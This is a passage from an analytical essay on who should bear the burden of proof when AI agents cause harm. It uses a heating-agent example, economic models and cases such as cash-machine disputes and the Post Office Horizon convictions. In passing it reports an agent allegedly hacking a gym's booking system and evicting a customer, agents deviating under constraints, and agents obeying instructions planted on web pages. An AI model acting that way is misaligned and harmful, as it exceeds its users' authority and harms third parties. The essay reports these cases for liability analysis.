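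A presumption of fault fails for the same reason. At 40%, a landlord with neither logs nor limits expects to pay €10,800, which is less than the €15,500 cost of both. The presumption would change what this landlord buys only if it also covered the causal link. Article 10(4) of the revised Product Liability Directive allows this in claims against manufacturers. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have gone that far.

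The effect also depends on how easily a firm can rebut the presumption. This landlord would go back to buying neither logs nor limits if landlords without logs lost less than about 52% of their cases. Courts applying the revised directive could therefore weaken its effect on logging considerably if they let vendors rebut a presumption merely by raising a doubt.

Legislators could instead require logs. The landlord could then choose only between logs alone and logs with limits. Each option costs the same whether the claimant must prove fault or the court presumes it, so the landlord buys limits under either rule. Moving the burden of proof changes its behaviour only if it can choose to have no evidence.

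### When the burden makes no difference to care

Hay and Spier (1997) derived a version of this result in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. They assumed that both sides have the same conclusive evidence about the defendant's care and can present it cheaply. The side with the burden presents the evidence if it helps and otherwise loses. Under either rule, defendants pay damages if and only if they were careless, so moving the burden does not change how much care they take, provided the law demands only precautions that are worth their cost.

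In their model, the burden affects only the cost of lawsuits. The claimant should have it if

P(careless) × claimant's cost of proof < P(careful) × defendant's cost of proof

A claimant with the burden of proof produces evidence only if the defendant was careless, while a defendant with the burden produces it only if he was careful. If one landlord in ten is careless, the claimant should therefore have the burden unless proof costs her more than nine times what it costs the landlord. A difference that large is unlikely for a car crash with witnesses. It is more likely for an agent's log, which the landlord's engineer may be able to search in an afternoon, while the claimant needs a court order and an expert.

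The probabilities should also reflect what the court already knows about the accident, which is how Hay and Spier explain res ipsa loquitur.

They did not claim that the burden has no effect on care in practice. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, dropped the assumption that the evidence is always complete. They found, consistent with the landlord's behavior, that presuming negligence strengthens a defendant's reasons to take care when claimants struggle to prove fault, and that presuming no negligence weakens them.

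Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, argues that the burden affects care even in Hay and Spier's model. A careful firm that has the burden must pay for proof after each accident, and a dangerous activity causes many accidents even when firms are careful. He thinks a reversed burden and strict liability suit opposite kinds of activity, although European courts often treat them as near substitutes. His test is the ratio of the chance of an accident without care to the chance with care. If the ratio is close to 1, an accident is poor evidence of fault, and much of the harm remains however careful firms are. He then prefers strict liability, because it gives firms a reason to do less of the activity. If the ratio is high, he favours reversing the burden.

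For the landlord the result is 3%/1% = 3, which somewhat supports a presumption. An agent that rewrites databases might have a 3% yearly chance of destroying one without limits and a 2.8% chance with the best known limits. Strict liability would suit that agent better, if victims can prove that it did the damage.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns what one party did, putting the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on behaviour. Existing law mostly does this, since claimants have to prove the defendant's negligence and defendants have to prove the claimant's. The finding seems to contradict the landlord example, but it concerns a contest over evidence, and the landlord's most important decision is whether to create any. A good argument for leaving the burden on claimants where logs reliably exist may therefore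 not hold where firms can choose not to keep them.

### Lawsuits, mistakes and useful agents

The example also leaves out the cost of lawsuits. Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, find that strong presumptions in favour of defendants prevent lawsuits but encourage carelessness, and that strong presumptions in favour of claimants do the opposite. Moderate presumptions lead to some lawsuits and some carelessness. Deffains and Fluet (2012), whose model includes moral motives, would put the burden of proof on claimants when lawsuits are rare and on defendants when they are frequent.

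In the landlord example, if fewer than about 57% of victims sue, the landlord buys neither logs nor limits, even under the presumption. Under strict liability, it stops buying limits if fewer than 60% sue. This is a serious problem for small claims such as the tenant's. A presumption should encourage more victims to sue because it makes winning cheaper, but it cannot help those who never learn that an agent was involved.

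Courts also make mistakes, and firms may give up useful activities for fear of being wrongly held liable. Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the strength of evidence courts require should depend on how much harm an easier standard would deter and how much harmless activity it would discourage. Courts should accept fairly weak evidence if the harm is very large, firms can easily prevent it, and there is little harmless activity to discourage. They should demand strong evidence if the harm is small and hard to deter and firms might give up many useful agents. Kaplow finds almost no connection between these considerations and whether fault is more likely than not.

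*Preponderance of Evidence*, by Demougin and Fluet, gives more support to the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. It concludes that this standard, combined with the usual rules on which evidence a court may hear, gives defendants the greatest incentive to take care, even if the two sides have unequal access to evidence and may distort it. This conclusion is only about care, whereas Kaplow also counts the useful activity that firms give up.

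Rules also affect whether a firm uses an agent at all. Suppose an agent saves the landlord €18,000 a year, but its total cost to everyone is €22,000 even with limits. The landlord should not use it, and under strict liability won't, but under the presumption the landlord's cost is €15,500, so it will. Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument for holding AI developers strictly liable. In his view, courts applying negligence law consider whether a developer took reasonable precautions, not whether it should have gone ahead at all.

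Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it careless to release a model if too much risk remains. He also points out that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If the heating agent saved tenants €6,000 a year on top of the landlord's €18,000, it would be worth using, but strict liability would still stop the landlord from doing so unless it could charge tenants for their savings. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the agent. A landlord can recover much of its tenants' savings through the rent, while a developer whose model helps strangers find security flaws may recover very little of the benefit.

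### Treating silence as bad news

Courts might get firms to produce logs without any formal presumption, by assuming the worst about a firm that stays silent. Suppose ten firms have logs that would convince a court that their chances of having been careless are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If none of them shows its log, the court can only assume the average, 50%, for each. The five firms below 50% do better by showing theirs. The average for the other five is then 75%, so the firms at 55% and 65% show theirs too. This continues until only the firm at 95% is silent, and the court can infer from its silence that its log is the most damaging.

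Hay and Spier describe a simpler case with a video whose authenticity nobody disputes. Both sides know what it shows and expect the claimant to win if nobody plays it. A defendant who had been careful would play it. If the defendant doesn't play it, the court can conclude that he was careless, whether it needs to be 1% or 99% sure.

The argument holds only if the court knows that the firm has the log, the firm knows what the log contains, and the log is cheap to show and impossible to fake. The first condition often fails. Adams (2012), in *Reconsidering Spoliation Doctrine Through the Lens of Tort Law*, notes that electronic records are so expensive to manage and store that businesses frequently use systems that delete them automatically. A careful firm may therefore have no log to show.

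Suppose a court sees 100 landlords, of whom 30 were careless, and 60% of both groups have deleted their logs for innocent reasons. The other careful landlords show their logs and the other careless ones hide theirs. That leaves 42 careful and 30 careless landlords without a log in court, so the chance that a silent one was careless is

30 / (42 + 30) ≈ 42%

The missing logs raise the court's estimate that the landlord was careless above 30%, but not enough for the claimant to win. If only 20% of the careful landlords lacked logs, the estimate would be 30 / (14 + 30) ≈ 68%, and she would win.

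The inference therefore becomes more reliable once courts start to draw it, because careful landlords then have a reason to keep their logs. Hay and Spier noticed this circularity. If everyone expects silent defendants to lose, careful defendants bring evidence, so silence suggests guilt. But defendants have no reason to bring evidence when everyone expects claimants without it to lose, and a court can then infer nothing from their silence. Either expectation can sustain itself, and the burden of proof can determine which one does. This is a good reason to announce a presumption in advance, so that careful firms can start keeping logs before a court holds their silence against them.

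In *Evidentiary Foul Play*, Dale Nance objects to the related practice of drawing adverse inferences against parties that tamper with evidence. He wants courts to sharply reduce it because such inferences are ambiguous and may prejudice jurors. He thinks judges should deal with misconduct before trial, using the penalties they already have. That may be the better way to treat a firm that shreds its records after a claim arrives. But if the firm lawfully kept no log, the judge has no misconduct to punish, and the court still has to decide who loses.

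### Tampering before there is a dispute

Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, counts preventing a record from being created as tampering, along with shredding and forging. Courts mostly punish tampering that happens close to a lawsuit. Sanchirico thinks this makes more sense than it seems to critics, who complain that it only encourages firms to tamper earlier. Long before a lawsuit, a manufacturer cannot easily tell which records will hurt it, so it gains less from getting rid of any of them. As a trial approaches, the damaging records become obvious, and courts then need penalties to protect them.

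His argument works for a firm choosing which entries to delete. A landlord cannot know whether its next lawsuit will be about a frost, a gas leak or an overcharged tenant, so it might delete an entry that would have cleared it. But the argument is much weaker for a firm deciding whether to keep logs at all. A landlord without limits already knows that complete logs would hurt it on average. In the example, they would raise its yearly cost from €3,000 to €30,000 if claimants must prove fault. Language models may also make selective deletion easier, since one could read a year of entries and pick out those a claimant's lawyer would want.

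A presumption gives firms a reason to keep logs, but not necessarily honest ones. A landlord might record that a caretaker approved each shutdown but omit that the caretaker never read the requests. If such a log let a landlord without limits win 60% of its cases, its yearly cost would be €3,000 + €12,000 = €15,000. Real limits and an honest log would cost €15,500, so the landlord would choose the misleading log and skip the limits. Courts can discourage this by treating a suspicious gap in a log like a missing log. Standards for what a log must contain would make gaps easier to spot.

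Firms may also log too much. Under the presumption, the landlord would pay up to €8,500 a year for logs that prevent no accidents, because they save it that much in court. It might also store tenants' private messages just in case, or make staff approve harmless actions to have the approvals on file. Kaplow mentions defensive medicine, in which doctors who fear lawsuits avoid risky patients or treatments. Excessive logging would have a similar cause. Strict liability gives firms less reason to log too much, because paperwork is not a defence.

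### Should firms be able to keep their logs private?

*Investing in Private Evidence* (Parisi and Guerra, 2022) examines optional recording technologies such as dashcams and black-box recorders. It finds that courts would get more evidence if the other side could not demand the recordings, because people are more willing to record themselves when the recording cannot be used against them.

Suppose the landlord's engineers would gain €5,000 a year from logs that help them find faults. If claimants must prove fault and can obtain the logs, a landlord without limits still won't keep logs. If the logs were private, it would keep them, because they would cost €3,000 and bring in €5,000 without affecting its lawsuits. But it would still have no reason to buy limits, and it would show the logs only when they helped its case.

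A presumption of fault removes much of the same fear without making the logs secret. A careless landlord loses 90% of its cases with or without logs, so keeping them does little to worsen its position. Disclosure still helps establish the causal link and keep the landlord honest, since a claimant who can see the whole log can check the part the landlord chose to show.

In international cases, the burden of proof and the disclosure rules can also come from different countries. Parisi, Pi and Guerra, in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, study accidents that happen in Europe but lead to lawsuits in America. Courts generally apply their own procedure but may apply foreign law to the substance of a claim, and countries disagree about whether the burden of proof is procedure or substance. If an American court treated it as substance, a European firm could face both a European presumption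 and American disclosure. Parisi, Pi and Guerra find that treating it as procedure keeps complementary rules together. A European landlord that buys its agent from an American vendor may not know which combination to plan for.

### Choosing not to test

Test reports create the same problem as logs, but earlier. Ramakrishnan cites two American law professors who wrote about toxic products in 1997. Margaret Berger explained why a company may rationally decide against testing its products and disclosing the results. Wendy Wagner (not the Berlin professor) discussed how requiring victims to prove causation rewards manufacturers for staying ignorant.

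A developer that tests its model can cite the tests as proof of care. But the test reports may also help a claimant prove that the model caused her injury, and the developer may have to pay punitive damages if they show it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, whose makers face regulators that can demand safety information. Outsiders cannot easily run the tests instead, because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

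He doubts that strict liability would solve this, because juries could still award higher damages against a developer that had behaved badly. Evidence that a model can cause harm would also cost the developer more, because the developer could no longer defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

A presumption gives a vendor a better reason to test, because a vendor that never simulated a frost has little evidence to rebut it. Under California's *Barker* rule, for example, the vendor would have to justify its design without figures for how often the agent turns off the heating. But a vendor that suspects the agent will do badly and does not want to pay for a fix may still prefer not to test. If it finds that the agent fails in three of ten simulated frosts and sells the agent anyway, the test report could cost it far more than having no report.

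Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they harm someone and have not investigated or disclosed the harm, or have not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire such experts could be personally liable. He thinks even these measures would probably fall short, and wants regulators to ensure that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt. He is probably right about dangers that take months of expert work to find. A presumption may be enough for dangers that developers can find by simulating a few hundred frosts, which takes little work.

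### Open models leave less evidence

A developer can host a model on its own servers and log how customers use it, or release it openly for anyone to download and run on their own computers. If a criminal uses an open model in a cyberattack, the victim will often struggle to show which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan argues that requiring victims to prove causation therefore rewards developers for choosing open release, the riskier option.

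Suppose a hosted model has a 1% yearly chance of enabling an attack that does €1,000,000 of harm, and victims can trace 80% of such attacks to the model. If the developer releases it openly, the chance rises to 3%, but victims can trace only 10%. The developer's expected payments are then:

| Rule | Hosted | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €8,000 | €3,000 |
| Negligence, if courts consider open release careless | €400 | €2,700 |
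| Negligence, if courts consider neither careless | €400 | €150 |

The negligence figures assume, as before, that a careful firm loses 5% of the cases that reach court and a careless one 90%. Under strict liability, the developer saves €5,000 a year by choosing the release that triples the expected harm. Negligence law can reverse this, as Ramakrishnan says, but only if courts treat an open release as careless. Courts often should not do so, because open models also let outsiders do safety research and help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems.

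Presuming that a particular open model was involved would be a poor solution, because its developer cannot log what strangers do on their own computers and so could rarely prove that the attacker used a different model. In *Presumption of Negligence* (2015), Guerra, Luppi and Parisi propose putting the burden on the "best discovery-bearer", judged partly by who can most effectively invest in technology that records evidence. If a landlord runs an open model in its heating system, that party is more likely to be the landlord or its vendor than the developer. There may be no suitable party if an anonymous criminal runs the model.

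### Why a firm might keep logs anyway

Firms also keep logs so that engineers can find out why an agent failed. If the landlord's logs are worth €5,000 a year for this purpose, strict liability no longer discourages keeping them, because the cost of buying both logs and limits falls to €20,000, below the €22,000 for limits alone. But if claimants must prove fault, the logs would have to be worth more than €12,500 before the landlord kept any. It would then buy limits as well, because otherwise the logs would show that it had none.

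Insurance can have a similar effect. If an insurer cannot tell whether the landlord has limits, it may charge for the full risk, about €30,000 a year under strict liability before its own costs and profit. If the insurer can see from logs that the limits are in place and that staff do not bypass them, a fair premium falls to about €10,000. The landlord then has good reason to spend €3,000 on logs even though they are no defence in court. An insurer that inspected the agent's settings once a year might not need logs, but it would miss a limit that somebody switched off every weekend. If the insurer does not check at all, insurance weakens the landlord's reasons to take care, because the premium is the same with or without limits.

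A firm that has paid a victim may also want logs to help it recover the money from its supplier. Under strict liability, a landlord with limits expects to pay €10,000 a year. Logs would pay for themselves if they allowed it to recover more than 30% of that from the vendor. The landlord loses this reason to keep logs if the vendor's contract validly excludes such claims, and the reason is weaker if the logs might show that the landlord's own settings were to blame.

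## What happened in other fields when the burden was moved?

The landlord's figures are invented, and few people have measured how a burden of proof changes what firms do. The best-known comparison is of cash machines around 1990, when American banks had to prove that a customer had authorised a disputed withdrawal, while British banks could usually blame the customer. Two other cases concern records. English courts presumed that the Post Office's computers worked, and German courts presume that a doctor skipped a step if the patient's file doesn't record it.

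### Phantom withdrawals

A customer denies making a withdrawal on her statement, but the bank's computer shows that somebody used her card and PIN. Ross Anderson observed in *Liability and Computer Security* that whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose such a dispute. The customer cannot find a fault inside the bank's system, and the bank cannot easily prove to a hostile expert that there is none.

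In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 put the burden of proof on the bank. In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a New York judge believed Dorothy Judd over Citibank, which insisted she must have made the withdrawals herself. When customers in Britain complained, their banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative. A code of practice later put the burden on the British banks, but they thought it was enough to state that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at that place and time.

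| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove the point | Bank | In practice, customer |
| False claims by customers | About $15,000 a year for the average bank | Bankers predicted an avalanche if they had to pay |
| Protection of PINs | Mostly software | Hardware security modules |
| Evidence for disputes | Cameras at machines in high-risk areas | The bank's own computer records |

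A hardware security module is a protected computer that handles PINs and keys so that the bank's programmers never see them unencrypted. Anderson found that British banks bought more of these devices than American banks did, even though American banks paid for the fraud. He concluded that British banks wanted something to point to in court. American banks could get only the security benefit, and most did not think it worth the price.

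The modules did little about the usual causes of fraud, which were blunders and dishonest staff. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson estimated that if a bank with 50,000 employees issued cards and PINs through its branches, staff might steal cards and PINs twice every working day. The thieves mostly used machines near the victim's home. British banks took this pattern as a sign that the customer had been careless, so thefts by their own staff made them more confident in their systems.

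Banks that turned complaints away also learned little about their own errors. In June 1992 a British minister put the error rate at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the banks' figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. For someone who uses a machine once a week for 50 years, the expected number of errors is then

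50 × 52 / 10,000 = 0.26

Some customers who complained were prosecuted at their bank's instigation. One was John Munden, a policeman who came home from holiday to find £460 missing. The bank's technical witness had written the system twenty years earlier. He had not properly investigated the withdrawals Munden disputed, or another 150 to 200 disputed by other customers. A court convicted Munden of attempted deception. He won his appeal in 1996, after the bank refused to let his expert examine its system.

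### How good is this evidence?

Anderson advised the claimants in the lawsuit, so he was not a neutral observer. In that case, 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million, as he recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). Advising them gave him unusual access to victims and former bank employees, but people who sue their bank are not a random sample of its customers.

His comparison also rests on the kind of equipment banks bought, rather than on total fraud losses or security budgets. For the United States, he relied on salesmen, who told him that about 300 of at least 1,000 bank processing centres had bought security modules by late 1990. He wrote elsewhere that the American rule had encouraged both cryptography and video, which only partly agrees with his comparison. A bank that must prove who took the money has good reason to buy a camera, but it might also want better protection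 for PINs.

The difference in equipment could have other causes. The United States had thousands of banks, many of them small, and Anderson mentions the modules' price, the difficulty of installing them and some banks' refusal to buy from anyone but IBM. He was also wrong to credit *Judd* with the American refund rule, since Congress had passed the Act two years earlier. Cash machines were still spreading when the rule was introduced, so there is no long earlier period to compare.

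The $15,000 figure should also be treated with caution. If it held for all of the roughly 10,000 American banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks, false claims would have cost them $150 million a year, and nobody can count the false claims that went undetected. Still, American banks operated under this rule for years without the flood of false claims that British banks predicted. The comparison is good evidence that banks could afford the burden of proof, but much weaker evidence that it made them more secure.

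### When an agent makes the payment

Under British regulations, which still largely follow the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a bank must now prove that it authenticated a disputed payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical breakdown. A record that somebody used the customer's card or password is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

| | US consumer account | EU payment account |
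|---|---|---|
| Who must prove authorisation | Bank | Bank |
| If the customer was careless | Carelessness alone does not increase her share of the loss, though late reporting can | She may bear the whole loss if the bank proves gross negligence |
| If she gave somebody else access | She generally pays for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them | Depends on what she consented to and whether sharing access was grossly negligent |

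Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay a plumber $200, and it pays him $2,000. Under the official commentary on the American rules, a customer who gives a relative or colleague access is fully liable even if that person exceeds their authority. The bank would argue that the same applies to an agent, or to the company that runs it. The bank would still have the burden of proof, but could meet it by showing that she had handed over the password. The Act covers transfers by another "person", a word written without software in mind.

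The result may differ if a criminal planted instructions on a web page and the agent obeyed them. American rules treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained access by fraud, but here the criminal never had the password. Finding out whether the agent misunderstood the customer or obeyed a criminal requires the agent's log, which the bank doesn't have.

An undated clause in JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* makes customers responsible for an agent's mistakes, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Under the bank's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), its records of a customer's instructions are also "binding and conclusive" unless they contain an obvious error. This resembles the old British position, but American consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Act, and the terms of use preserve the bank's duties under applicable law. The agent clause therefore probably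 adds little if the Act leaves the loss with the customer, and has no effect if the Act puts the loss on the bank. Businesses are more exposed because the Act protects only consumer accounts. A letting company whose agent overpays a gas bill would have to rely on its contract and commercial payments law.

Wells Fargo also planned to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November 2026, according to Beliūnas's *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported similar warnings from three of Wells Fargo's competitors. By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

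Some banks have also shut agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Bank of America would limit agents' access until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and JPMorgan said it would block them too. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that many customers had given an agent their username and password.

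The banks may be limiting agents because they fear having to pay for them, but they also have another motive. Agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion interest-free, and paying 3 percent on it would cost them about $47 billion a year. A bank worried about that would want to block agents regardless of the law on disputed payments.

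European law limits agents more directly. For most online payments, the customer must confirm her identity in two ways, with a code tied to the amount and the recipient. An agent therefore often cannot finish a payment by itself, though some payments, such as small ones, are exempt. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where these checks may not apply. International payments attract more fraud anyway, so the checks cannot account for the whole difference.

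### The Post Office and the reliable computer

Sub-postmasters run post office branches in Britain, mostly as independent businesses. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they pay it and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

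Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after the Law Commission concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Formally, this moved only the burden of production. If a defendant produced some evidence of a fault, the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable.

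Few sub-postmasters could bring that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more disclosure before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without much of it, and she was convicted of stealing £74,000 and went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

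The burden of proof also caused trouble in civil cases. In 2007 the High Court held that Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, was bound by accounts he had signed unless he could show they were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not show this. He had to pay the shortfall of about £26,000, plus £321,000 in legal costs.

It is hard to say how many of these people the old rule would have saved, and nobody has measured the presumption's separate effect. Horizon reached the branches at about the time Parliament repealed section 69 and the new presumption took effect. The old requirement was also easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and the Post Office broke disclosure duties it already had.

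In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases, without proposing a specific replacement. Deciding which computers to cover is part of the difficulty. Almost every prosecution now involves digital evidence, and proving that every phone and breathalyser works would be very slow. The ministry wanted to separate evidence that software generates from material that a device records, such as text messages, but an agent's log may contain both. The call did not cover civil claims.

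If the tenant's flat is in Leeds and the letting company produces a log showing the heating on all night, a court would start by assuming that the system that produced the log had worked. The neighbour who remembers cold radiators could give her enough evidence to challenge that assumption, but a tenant in a detached house might have no such witness. The presumption would help her just as much if the log showed the agent turning off the heating at ten. In practice it helps firms more often, because they hold the records and have less reason to volunteer the damaging ones.

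### The step the doctor did not record

German medical law counts gaps in a patient's record against the doctor. Doctors must record the important steps in a patient's treatment and keep the file for ten years. Under section 630h(3) of the Civil Code, if a medically necessary and important step is missing from the file, or the doctor has not kept the file, the court presumes that the doctor did not take the step. The doctor can rebut this presumption, for example with a nurse's testimony. The patient normally still has to prove that the omission harmed her, unless it was a gross error.

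The quality of the record matters too. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court ruled in a case about an eye doctor whose software let users change entries without leaving a trace. It held that an entry in such a file is not by itself evidence that the doctor carried out the examination it describes.

A similar rule for agents, presuming that unrecorded steps did not happen, would work well for precautions. If the vendor has no record of simulating a frost, the court would presume that it never did. If the letting company has no record that a caretaker approved the shutdown, the court would presume that nobody approved it. But the rule would help the company when the tenant tries to prove that the agent turned off the heating, because the court would presume that an unrecorded shutdown never happened. She would instead need the court to draw an adverse inference from the missing log.

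The German rule's effects on doctors are largely unknown. The legislature wrote it into the Civil Code in 2013, but courts had already applied it for decades, so comparing care before and after 2013 would reveal little. No study seems to have isolated its effect on patient safety or on how much doctors write down.

Complaints about paperwork would not settle whether moving the burden of proof caused it, because doctors in the United States also do a lot of paperwork under different rules of proof. In a 2016 study, Christine Sinsky and colleagues watched 57 American doctors for 430 hours and found that they spent 49 percent of their time on electronic records and desk work and 27 percent face to face with patients. Billing and software design could explain much of that desk work.

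There is better evidence that fear of lawsuits changes treatment. In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty personnel treated in military hospitals, who could not sue for malpractice, with other patients in the US military health system, who could. Spending on hospital care was about 5 percent lower when patients could not sue, and the researchers found no measurable harm to patients. This supports the worry that firms under a presumption would spend money on precautions that protect only themselves. But the study measured the effect of being open to lawsuits at all, and moving the burden of proof within a lawsuit is a smaller change.

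### From cash machines to heating agents

The bank, the Post Office and the doctor each controlled the evidence, as the letting company did before it deleted its log. When an agent makes payments, different companies hold different parts of the evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A bank cannot buy another company's log the way it could buy a camera for its cash machine, so putting the burden on the bank may lead it to keep agents out. JPMorgan's terms require agents to identify themselves, which would at least show the bank which payments they made.

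How often a party handles similar disputes matters as much as its control of the evidence. A bank handles so many small disputes that an occasional undeserved refund is a predictable expense, and a cluster of complaints can reveal a fault. The vendor of a heating agent may be in a similar position if it serves thousands of buildings. A small letting company might see one burst pipe in ten years and learn very little from paying for it. Repeated cases don't help, though, if nobody compares them. The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that they were the only ones having problems with Horizon.

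The cash-machine rule is a poorer guide when the harm is large. Returning $200 to a customer who may be lying costs a bank little, and the amount in dispute is already on her statement. A flood or an injury can cost a firm hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the claimant still has to establish how much she lost and what caused it. But faking a flood is much harder than falsely denying a withdrawal. False claims, which bankers feared, should therefore worry the vendor of a heating agent less than the vendor of an agent that manages files, whose customers could delete their own photographs and blame the software.

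## Should the developer, the deployer or the user have to prove what happened?

A bank customer who disputes a withdrawal usually deals with one firm, but someone harmed by an agent may face a lab, a vendor, a deployer and a user (the person who gives the agent its task). Someone who runs an agent for themselves is both deployer and user. If the law takes the burden of proof off the victim, it has to place that burden on one or more of these parties.

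The law could place the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence, whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, or whoever chose to run the agent. These are often different parties.

| Accident | Who holds most of the evidence | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Who chose to run the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heating agent lets a building freeze | Letting company for the settings; vendor for the design and tests | Usually the vendor | Letting company |
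| A personal agent hacks a gym's booking system | Developer, if it hosts the agent | Developer | User |
| A lab's agents break into another company during a test | Lab | Lab | Lab |

In an Australian case reported by Axios, a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. Making him prove what happened would be pointless, because he may have typed one sentence and seen nothing of what followed. If the developer ran the agent on its own servers, the developer could look up what the agent did.

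Still, there are reasons to put the burden of proof on the person who chose to run the agent. He wanted the benefit, and the victim can usually find him. The tenant, for example, knows who her landlord is but has probably never heard of the lab that built the agent.

The cheapest way to prevent an accident can vary from one building to the next. Suppose the vendor has 2,000 customers and could build in a minimum temperature for €20,000. If each customer instead spent €40 of staff time setting its own minimum, the total would be €80,000, so the vendor should build it in. But if one building has pipes in an unheated loft and needs a higher minimum, only its landlord is likely to know.

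The worst conflict arises when the developer knows the model but the deployer set the permissions. Suppose the developer recommends that the agent only suggest shutdowns, but the letting company gives it full control of the boiler. The company could have prevented the freeze at no cost by following the recommendation. But if the company has to prove why the model turned off the heating, it will be unable to, however careful it was, and the developer will be equally unable to explain the company's choice of permissions.

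A court could instead make each firm prove what happened in the part it controls. The letting company would have the burden of proof on permissions and approvals, the vendor on built-in limits and tests, and the lab on the model. This seems fairer than giving one firm the whole burden. But it does not settle who should lose when nobody knows whether the agent or the boiler caused the harm, unless the court decides that question against the firm that deleted the log.

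### The phantom agent

*The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper (Gervais and Nay, 2026), also divides responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers shape an agent's behaviour through its architecture, training data and objectives. Deployers choose the setting, the safeguards and who has access, integrators build the agent into a firm's routines, and users decide how far to rely on it. Gervais and Nay oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because this could shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control. They would attribute the agent's conduct to those people, much as the law attributes an employee's conduct to an employer.

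They also ran experiments in which agents met one failure after another. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its goal. Under extreme constraints, some agents switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, although nothing in their prompts suggested either. Fifty trials are too few to show how often agents surprise people at work, but they do suggest that a user's instruction can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. That is a reason not to make the user explain what the agent did.

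Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against defendants who control an agent's deployment but cannot reconstruct its behaviour. This would work well against a letting company that deleted its log, but it would be harsh on one that kept a complete log and still cannot explain the model, especially since Gervais and Nay think that even developers cannot fully explain their models. A court should ask the deployer only for what it can record. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the white paper, lists permissions, approval steps, test records and the configuration at the time of the accident.

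Sometimes the user and the agent work out a harmful plan together. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) distinguishes these cases from those where the user uses the agent as a tool and those where the agent goes off course by itself. Yao would leave the tool cases to ordinary product law and, for the other two, draws on the law about people who act together. The distinction makes sense, but a court would need the conversation between the user and the agent to apply it, and the developer may have the only copy.

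### How the EU directive divides the chain

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets the tenant sue several firms, and Article 15 bars them from limiting their liability to her by contract.

| Firm | When it is liable for a defective agent |
|---|---|
| Firm that built the agent, or had it built | Always, unless it proves an exemption |
| Firm that sells somebody else's agent as its own brand | As if it had built the agent |
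| Component maker, such as the lab | If its component was defective and made the agent defective |
| Importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Reseller | If no liable firm in the EU can be found and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Firm that substantially modifies the agent | As a manufacturer, if it then supplies the agent or puts it into service |

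A model that the vendor accesses over the internet can be a component, because the directive's definition includes intangible items and connected services. The vendor is liable for a defective component it integrated, even if the lab is also liable. If a hobbyist supplied the model free and open-source, outside any business, the directive does not apply to the hobbyist, and only the vendor is liable for the model.

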